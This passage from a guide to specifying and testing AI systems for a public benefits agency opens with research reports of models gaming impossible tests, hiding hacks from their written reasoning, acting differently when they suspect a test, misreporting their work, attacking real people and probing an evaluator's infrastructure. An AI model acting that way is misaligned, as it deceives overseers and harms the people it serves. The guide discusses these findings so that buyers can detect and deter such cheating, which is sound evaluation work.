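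The definition also needs a list of permitted sources, because METR's phrase "disallowed by the task" works only where the task states what it disallows. An assistant that looks something up on the web might consult the agency's public benefits calculator, which the agency wants, or a leaked copy of the test, which it does not.

### Tasks that no system can pass honestly

METR had to find the cheating by examining and judging runs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids most of that judgement by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 and 2. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass shows that the model violated them, and the pass rate measures how often it cheats. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger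 models generally cheated more.

Anthropic has since tested its own models on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's results, reports hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. When the prompt included an instruction not to hack, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. The rise may be noise, but a buyer still cannot assume that an instruction against cheating will work on every model or every kind of task.

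Not every study finds that stronger models cheat more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training substantially affect this behaviour. The tasks and models differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so both findings may be right. A buyer cannot infer a system's cheating rate from its general ability and needs to measure it directly.

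Cheating rates on impossible tasks, where honest work cannot succeed, also do not show how much cheating inflates an ordinary score, because a system can pass solvable tasks by doing the work. The agency could apply the same principle by putting deliberately wrong answers to a few questions in the answer key, such as an absurd payment date, and leaving those questions out of the error rate. An assistant that gives the absurd date has almost certainly seen the key.

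More recent models appear to cheat less. In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. The next lowest rate was about 30%, for Claude Opus 5.5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection. A lower detected rate is therefore good news only if evaluators can still detect cheating as well as before.

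### Penalising the visible sign

Google has measured one way that training can make reward hacking harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a fuller account. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

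If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, the model did not mention 112. By the end there would be 1,260 hacks, and it would not mention about 459 of them, roughly four times as many. The number it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to 801. An evaluator who counted hacking-related terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

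This was a small run, and Google did not use it to build any production model. Still, the penalty appears to be the cause, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises it for mentioning hacks. In the experiments with open models, the researchers added a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point, and the model still learned to hack while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

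For a buyer, this is the causal form of Goodhart's law. An admission in the reasoning is useful evidence of cheating as long as no one rewards or penalises it. If the agency's contract deducted money each time the assistant's log contained a phrase such as "I will guess", the vendor could train the assistant to stop writing the phrase but keep guessing. The agency should instead deduct money for wrong answers and use the log only to investigate them. METR praised OpenAI for similarly not training against the chain of thought.

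### When a model suspects a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model may recognise a test from its wording without anyone planning it. AISI tracks this when it tests models before release and reports the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

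The 96% counts how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that 96% of the results are wrong, or that the model behaved better than it would have in use. The figure would mean more alongside the rate in real conversations, because a model that has the same suspicion in nearly every real conversation cannot use it to tell tests from real use. The figure does rule out the argument that good behaviour in the test must be typical because the model had no idea it was being tested.

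*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer cannot correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

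OpenAI tried to estimate the effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. In each long task, the model met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what the Volkswagen case would suggest. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its true purpose and stating a false one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

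peralice's result at first seems to conflict with this. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. But the line reveals more than the existence of a test. It says that the test concerns behaviour, which is close to telling the model the purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen found that purpose was what mattered. peralice calls the work tentative, after only a couple of days of research on one obvious trap, so it cannot establish how Fable 5.2 behaves in general. It is nonetheless a clear case of a score that depended on a single sentence.

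A model's bad behaviour in a test still matters if the model suspected it was being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replays, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat these attacks as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

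The agency could measure the effect on its own assistant by asking the same questions in two forms, one tidy and numbered like a test, and the other written like claimants' messages, with spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and a complaint about the phone queue. If the assistant got 1.5% of the first set wrong and 4% of the second, the first figure would be a poor guide to the service claimants would receive. The assistant might be recognising the test or just handling messy writing badly, and the agency would need further trials to tell which. The cause hardly matters for the purchase, because claimants would face the 4% error rate either way.

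### Reading transcripts and isolating the scorer

The most direct check on cheating is to read what the system did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. For its study of cheating, it also used a language model as a monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions and mark where the tested model broke the rules. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. It still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts.

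Asking a system whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. The models in AISI's study did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often omitted the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write at each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating. The 2025 finding that a monitor works much better when it can read the reasoning is therefore less promising. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

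A model's account of its own work can mislead human readers too. When peralice's automatic graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the runs, relied on the model's account, and concluded that the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used, in ways that materially changed what the solution did. The agency's reviewers should therefore compare what the assistant wrote with what it did. If it cites a regulation, they should check the log to see whether it opened that regulation.

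AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it publishes. It accepts that reviewers can only count the cheating they find. Review also delays results. A buyer with a few thousand short conversations can have an automated monitor check all of them and people read every one it flags. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because that is the only way to estimate how much cheating the monitor misses.

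Reviewers have less to find if the system cannot reach the scorer. An accidental misconfiguration made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it attempted to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. After the separate incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. AISI made these changes mainly to protect outsiders, and no one has yet measured how much they reduce cheating.

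The agency's case is simpler because it can collect all the assistant's answers, disconnect the assistant, and then load the answer key on a different machine. If the assistant needs the web, the agency can supply a saved copy of the official pages. Keeping the key separate protects it but doesn't fix a scorer that accepts bad answers, so a reply listing four possible payment dates would still pass. The saved copy may also make the test easier to recognise, because the live pages keep changing while real claimants ask questions.

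### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, introduced in June 2026, makes a test resemble real use by building it from recent conversations between users and an existing model. The evaluator removes one of the existing model's replies from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the new replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often users will see them after release, which OpenAI can then check by taking the same measurement on live traffic.

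*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper, reports that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these replays as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. It also reports that the method forecast much better than the alternatives when the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests on GPT-5 models. These results are promising evidence that the method can detect large changes between versions. A pass mark requires more precision, because the agency must tell an error rate of 1.8% from one of 2.3%, which differ by a factor of less than 1.3.

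Replaying past messages doesn't reliably reveal rare failures. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A benefits agency would have far fewer messages to replay, so it could reliably detect only more frequent failures. With 20,000 messages, it would have about a one in ten chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 200,000. Deliberately difficult questions would work better than replays for finding an assistant that very occasionally tells someone to close a valid claim.

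The other difficulty is access to users' conversations, which are private. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the developer has them. OpenAI has tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute that outside evaluators could use, but WildChat's users were not asking the agency about housing payments.

The agency is better placed than most outsiders because claimants already write to it. It could remove names and case numbers from last year's messages and send them to each bidder's assistant. Opening messages would work best, because later ones replied to a human adviser and might make no sense after the assistant's reply. The agency would need to check last year's answers against this year's rates. It would also have to find out whether any bidder had run its old helpline, because that bidder might have trained its assistant on the same messages.

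## Writing the requirement

A buyer can prevent several of these forms of gaming by wording the requirement carefully, before anyone collects test questions. Ordinary procurement documents often fail to do this. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F*, a contract checklist for criminal justice agencies that buy AI, tells agencies to specify accuracy requirements but does not define an error, and it has vendors propose the metrics. A vendor will propose a metric on which its product does well. US federal procurement terms require systems to be truthful, but nobody can test that requirement without first deciding which statements count, which version of the system has to make them, and who judges whether they are true.

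The drafting has seven steps:

1. Name the service or harm at stake.
2. Define the population of cases and how the evaluator draws from it.
3. Fix the exact configuration that the evaluator will test.
4. Define an error so that two judges working separately reach the same verdict.
5. Choose the measure.
6. Add a counter-measure for each cheap way to pass.
7. List forbidden conduct.

### The service and the cases

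The benefits agency is concerned that a claimant might lose money or miss a deadline because of what the assistant said or failed to say. Writing this down first helps to settle later arguments about which errors matter, such as whether a wrong payment date does (yes) or a wrong name for the minister does (no). The Pentagon also started with what mattered to it when it asked companies in 2026 for a system to test military AI. Peck reports in Defense News that it wanted the testers to identify which capabilities matter for a mission, break them into smaller measurable tasks and define a good score.

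The next step is to define the cases, which two tests of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 did differently. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, used the exact wording of Google's most common autocomplete searches (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tailored its questions to ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were under legal challenge. The first method approximates what voters ask, while the second focuses on places where a chatbot's information is likely to be out of date. Error rates from the two methods cannot be compared, and a vendor allowed to choose would probably prefer the first.

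The agency needs to test both ordinary and deliberately difficult questions, but in separate sets. Its 2% limit describes ordinary service, so it should apply to a random sample of claimants' real messages, including the badly spelled ones. The set of difficult questions should have its own limit.

### Letting the tested party decide the scope

New York City's Local Law 144 defines its measure exactly but its scope loosely. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, and to publish the report. According to AI Audits USA, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US practice treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign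 of possible discrimination, but the law itself sets no minimum.

A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not call a missing report a violation, because the employer might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool was out of scope.

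The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell short of that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could expose an employer to a discrimination claim, so selective publication plausibly explains the good results, though *Null Compliance* does not prove it. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group making up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly for indigenous groups.

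In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller found that the city was not checking employers' decisions well and called its enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors also criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the city had flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones, according to AI Audits USA. The city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

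Even with full compliance, the impact ratio would not have shown whether the tool measured anything useful, because it only compares groups. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency.

The agency should decide for itself, before the test, which messages count as questions and which of those are answerable. It should also collect extra questions from small groups instead of dropping those groups.

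### The configuration tested

Innovating for the Public Good's test led to a dispute over what it had tested. In its October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used the developer interface, a connection meant for other companies' software. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers from that interface against those from the website and found them comparable.

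Both could be right, since overall accuracy may be similar on the two routes even if one lacks a particular safeguard. Testers had known about the problem for years. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* describes a 2024 election test that also used developer interfaces, and acknowledges that their answers do not always match those on the chatbots' websites. If an assistant fails an agency's test during a purchase, its vendor could raise the same objection and delay the decision for months. The agency can avoid this by testing through the web page that claimants will use.

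A configuration includes the model's name and version, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, the documents it searches, its tools and filters, and settings such as temperature. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, so the website's behaviour can change while the model stays the same.

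All the results should also come from one configuration. EEMBC, an industry body that publishes benchmarks for small processors, requires the energy, performance and verification scores to come from the same firmware. Otherwise a vendor could tune the system for accuracy in one test and for speed in another. The agency should take its error rate, response time and cost per reply from the same run.

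The requirement must also specify how long a test conversation lasts. NPR tried five chatbots, and all of them at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four produced lists of candidates for some of NPR's invented voters. Telling the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals. A test that stopped after one message would have recorded five refusals. Some of the agency's test cases should therefore include a follow-up from an impatient claimant.

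### An error that two judges recognise

The definition of an error can change a result more than the choice of chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Gardner reports that 13.9% of the voting answers were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The headline figure in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) is that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. The two figures within each of the first two studies differ only because of what counted as a failure. Definitions do not explain all the variation between the studies, because they used different questions.

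The agency should base its definition of a wrong reply on the harm it named. A reply is wrong if a claimant who acted on it would lose money, miss a deadline or take a step the rules do not require. Suppose the rule allows 30 days to appeal and the assistant says "a month". October has 31 days, so a claimant who relied on that reply could appeal a day late, and the reply is wrong. The agency should collect such borderline cases in a marking guide, with a verdict and a reason for each.

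The guide also needs a rule for evasive replies. In the 2024 election test, an answer counted as inaccurate if a majority of the human testers said so. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* gives the example of a misleading answer in which Claude called fraud allegations in Georgia "a complex political issue" and omitted that official reviews had upheld the result. The agency could classify a similar reply about housing payments as either misleading or no answer, as long as the guide specifies which in advance.

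A majority vote hides how much the judges disagreed, because a vote of three to two counts the same as a unanimous one. The evaluator should therefore report agreement as well, but the plain percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two judges each read the same 1,000 replies and each marks 20 as wrong, but only 10 replies are on both lists. They agree on 980 replies, or 98%, yet each judge rejects half of the errors that the other found. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

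κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the probability that both judges independently say "right" plus the probability that both say "wrong", or 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The agency can pilot its guide on replies from any existing assistant before it invites bids. If kappa is low, the judges should discuss the replies they disagreed on, rewrite the guide and mark a fresh batch. A minimum kappa of 0.8 would be demanding but reasonable. It should apply to the pilot, so that neither side can later use a low kappa to reject a result it dislikes.

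### The measure and its counter-measures

The agency has chosen to measure the share of questions with wrong answers, but it still has to choose the denominator. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 answerable questions, declines 50 and gets 20 wrong. Its error rate is 2.0% of all questions but 2.1% of those it answered, so it passes under the first calculation and fails under the second. The agency's requirement refers to questions, so all 1,000 count, and the 5% limit on missing answers restricts how much the assistant can gain by declining.

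That limit is a counter-measure, a second measure that gets worse when a vendor takes a shortcut to improve the first. The buyer can work out which counter-measures it needs by imagining the product that would pass with the least effort from the vendor. After refusing to answer, the next shortcut for the agency's assistant is to give long replies. A reply that sets out every rule about housing payments probably contains the right one, and a judge may give it credit even though few claimants would find the answer. A limit of 150 words prevents this, but it could also tempt the vendor to cut conditions that a claimant needs to know, so the definition of a wrong reply must cover harmful omissions.

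An average also lets a vendor serve a small group badly and still meet the overall limit. Suppose 5% of questions come from claimants who write in Polish. An assistant could get 25% of those wrong and 0.75% of the others wrong, and its overall error rate would still be just under 2%. A similar gap appeared in the voting test, where 32% of Spanish questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The remedy is to set separate limits for each group. The agency sets them at 4% wrong and 8% unanswered, looser than the overall limits because results for small groups vary more by chance.

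Each added limit increases the cost of testing and makes a good assistant more likely to fail by chance. A limit meant to prevent gaming is worth adding only if the buyer can describe a low-effort product that would pass without it.

### Forbidden conduct

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks for the speed of machine-learning systems. The MLPerf (2019) rules for running trained models state that a system "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks". This forbids the method Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. The rule does not specify how a system might detect the benchmark, so an engineer cannot escape it by inventing a new detection method. Another rule forbids building any information about the content of the test data into the submission.

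These general rules come with examples of banned techniques. Submitters may not store replies to reuse for repeated queries, write the total number of queries into the code, or use their knowledge of the program that sends the queries to predict when it will pause. With one exception, they also may not use techniques that speed up an experiment of fixed length but would not work in a long-running service. A buyer can adapt this last rule to almost any product by banning techniques that would not help anyone outside the test. SPEC disqualified the Intel compiler results under a similar rule.

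MLPerf requires results to conform to the "letter and spirit" of its rules, and the organisation alone decides who may use its name. A government agency would find "spirit" harder to enforce in court, which is a reason to include the list of examples. The rules are less firm about choosing the best of several runs, which they discourage as "very naughty". The agency should instead specify in advance which run will count.

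A ban needs some way to detect violations. MLPerf required submitters to publish their source code, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets auditors examine anything they find suspicious. MLPerf's general submission rules also provide for code inspection and compliance testing. Inspection works less well for a language model, because the model may recognise a test without any line of code being responsible.

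### A clause for the benefits assistant

With these decisions made, "the system must be truthful" becomes the following draft:

1. The assistant shall answer claimants' questions about what they can claim, how much they will receive and what they must do by when.
2. The evaluator draws test questions at random from messages that claimants sent in the previous twelve months, removes personal details and keeps the original spelling. The agency marks the answerable questions before the test.
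3. The evaluator uses the claimants' web page. The model version, instructions, documents, tools, filters and settings are those that the vendor will use in service.
4. A reply is wrong if it makes a false statement about entitlement, amount, deadline or next step, or omits a condition that could cost the claimant money. The rules in force on the day of the reply decide what is true.
5. The assistant has given no answer if it declines, takes longer than 30 seconds, leaves out the fact requested or writes more than 150 words.
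6. Two trained judges mark each reply separately, using the agency's guide and without knowing which vendor supplied the assistant. A third judge settles disagreements, and the evaluator reports kappa.
7. The assistant shall give wrong answers on at most 2% of all questions and no answer on at most 5% of answerable ones. In each claimant group listed in the schedule, the limits are 4% and 8%. The evaluator adds questions from small groups and weights the overall results to match each group's real share.
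8. The vendor shall not obtain the test questions, store answers to them, or make the assistant detect a test and behave differently.

The second set, of deliberately difficult questions, would have its own clause. There the agency could define a serious error, such as telling someone to close a valid claim, and allow none in the answers.

### Attacking the draft

The draft clause still gives a vendor with a mediocre product several ways to pass. Before publishing it, the agency should ask someone who did not write it to act as that vendor and look for them.

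| What the vendor could do | Repair |
|---|---|
| Block difficult messages with an "off-topic" filter, then argue that the assistant never received them | Every message the evaluator sends counts, and the agency's marking before the test is final |
| Pad doubtful replies beyond 150 words, so that they fall under the 5% limit instead of the 2% limit | A false reply counts as wrong whatever its length |
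| Reply to every question with another question | The assistant may ask one question, and only if the guide lists a missing fact. The evaluator supplies the fact and marks the next reply |
| Add "please confirm this with an adviser" to every reply | A reply that tells the claimant to confirm the requested fact elsewhere counts as no answer, unless the guide calls for an adviser |
| Neglect carers who write in Polish, because the schedule lists carers and Polish speakers but not the combination | The agency fixes all the groups before the test but may keep some of them confidential until it ends |
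| Spend more computing time on each reply during the test than in service | The vendor states a limit on computing time per reply, and the evaluator compares the logs from the test and from service |

Appeals are another weakness. Suppose the judges mark 28 of 1,000 replies as wrong, and the vendor contests all 28 and wins nine. The error rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, and the assistant passes. But the vendor has no reason to contest the 972 replies the judges accepted. If the judges wrongly accepted just 1% of those, there are about ten more errors, and the true rate is about 2.9%. The repaired clause should have new judges mark the contested replies together with a random sample of the accepted ones, without knowing which are which. The evaluator then corrects the rate for both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted replies.

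Item 8 has a different problem, which is that the agency would have to prove the vendor acted deliberately. The agency can avoid this by asking questions both in test form and as ordinary messages, and requiring the assistant to meet the limits on the ordinary messages alone.

With these repairs, answering claimants properly should in most places be the easiest way left to pass, as long as the questions stay hidden.

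### A rule that can be public

Some requirements need no secrecy. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. One paragraph covers cut-ins, where a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

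The time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the vehicles divided by v, the difference in their speeds. The requirement uses the TTC at the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The formula follows from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a speed difference of v, a distance it would cover in v/12 seconds at that speed difference. The extra 0.35 s allows some time before the brakes take full effect. If the speed difference is 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s, which is a gap of 11.8 m. The car closes 3.5 m of that before it brakes and 8.3 m while it brakes.

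The pass criteria apply to any combination of conditions in which the system is designed to work, including the car's speed, the type of target and the curve of the lane. The approval authority chooses which combinations to test. A manufacturer that knows the formula still cannot tell which cases to prepare for, because there are too many. If it tunes the car to satisfy the formula at every speed and on every curve, the car will avoid these collisions. Volkswagen's engineers, in contrast, knew the exact driving schedule of the emissions test.

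The formula has limits that a manufacturer could exploit. It applies only if the other vehicle holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and brakes at once. To address this, the United Nations text adds that in other conditions the system shall not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy, and a general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions also applies. The formula also took repeated work. GRVA's *ALKS* (2020), from the UN working party on automated vehicles, records that the formula's terms were still open when Germany explained the reasoning behind the cut-in requirements. GRVA's *UN R157* later proposed clarifying the paragraph's time to collision, among other points.

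Part of the agency's requirement could work this way. The amount of a benefit depends on facts such as age, savings, rent and hours worked, and the agency already has a calculator that gives the right amount for any combination. It could publish a rule that the assistant's figure must match the calculator's across the whole range, then pick the combinations itself on the day of the test. A vendor that passed by having the assistant use the calculator correctly would have built what the agency wants. But most claimants' questions have no formula for the right reply, for example when someone has just separated from a partner and does not know which form to fill in.

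### Qualities without a formula

Automatic scores can be poor measures of the qualities that matter most to that claimant, such as clarity and tact. If a readability formula counts the words in each sentence, a vendor can improve its score by splitting sentences in half, even if the reply is no easier to follow. But if the requirement leaves out clarity, the vendor will have little reason to work on it.

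Alternatively, people can judge the quality under a fixed procedure. Regulation 157 does this where it has no formula. The car must be free of unreasonable risks, and assessors examine the manufacturer's safety analysis, spot-check selected hazards and have tests carried out on points the analysis raises. The assessors must be competent in named safety standards, and the regulation supplies a model form for recording the assessment. Much still depends on their judgement, but another assessor can follow what they did and challenge it. The Pentagon's request similarly had human experts assess workload, usability and mission performance, with comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

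To measure clarity, the agency could recruit five people who have recently claimed benefits, show each a question and the assistant's reply, and ask what they would do next. The reply passes if at least four describe the correct step. The evaluator can test this procedure like any other scorer, by giving the same replies to a second panel and reporting the agreement, including some replies that advisers have deliberately muddled, and checking that the panel's verdicts do not drift between the first day and the last. Asking people what they would do is also safer than asking whether they found the reply clear, because people may approve of a confident reply that doesn't help them.

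Panels are slow and expensive, so the agency could use them for perhaps only a few hundred replies. They also work better for some qualities than others. People may agree on whether a reply told them what to do but disagree on whether it was tactful. If trained judges cannot agree on tact after two revisions of the guide, the agency should leave it out of the pass mark and deal with it another way, such as by reserving the right to rewrite the assistant's standard phrases.

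## How many test cases are needed and where to set the pass mark

The draft clause limits wrong answers to 2% of all questions, but the evaluator can mark only a sample of them. The assistant's true error rate is the share it would get wrong across all the questions claimants might send, and the rate in a sample can differ from this by chance. The agency has to decide how many questions to ask and how many errors to allow. To show that the true rate is below 2%, it must allow errors on fewer than 2% of the sampled questions.

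### What an observed 2% shows

If the assistant gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. An interval calculated this way would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If the agency accepts any assistant with 20 errors or fewer, one with a true error rate of 2% passes 56% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 2.5% passes 18% of the time.

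A vendor may quote a narrower interval that covers only accuracy on the test's own questions. NIST points out that the interval for the wider population of similar questions must also account for chance in which questions the evaluator drew. Two models can differ significantly on the test's questions but not on the wider population. The agency needs the wider interval because claimants will send new questions.

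NAAIMES advises evaluators to report this uncertainty and to choose the number of questions by power analysis, which calculates how often a test of a given size would detect the effect it is designed to find. But its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so buyers have to work out the pass mark themselves.

### A test that allows no errors

The simplest plan is to require a clean run. If the true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of no errors in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants an assistant at the 2% limit to pass at most 5% of the time, and a worse one passes less often still. It therefore needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because ln(1 − p) is negative:

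n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 2% limit this gives 148.3, so the agency needs 149 questions answered without an error. A 1% limit needs 299 and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. Surgeons use a shortcut for the same calculation, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to doctors who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without the complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

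The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is useless here because after 149 replies with no errors it runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. When errors are rare, even several hundred may be too few. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation behind these intervals only where they expect more than 30 failures. At a 2% error rate, that would take 1,500 questions. The pass rates below come from the binomial distribution, so they don't depend on this approximation.

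Requiring a clean run keeps the agency's test small, but it can fail an honest vendor whose assistant meets the limit. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering all 149 questions without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 0.034%, nearly 60 times better than the contract requires.

### The buyer's risk and the vendor's risk

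The agency can reduce that unfairness by asking more questions and allowing some errors. The buyer's risk is the chance that an assistant at the limit passes, and the vendor's risk is the chance that a good assistant fails. Industrial inspectors call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. To calculate the vendor's risk, the agency must first define a good assistant, which here means one with a true error rate of 1%.

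| Questions | Errors allowed | Chance that a 2% assistant passes | Chance that a 1% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15% | 95% |
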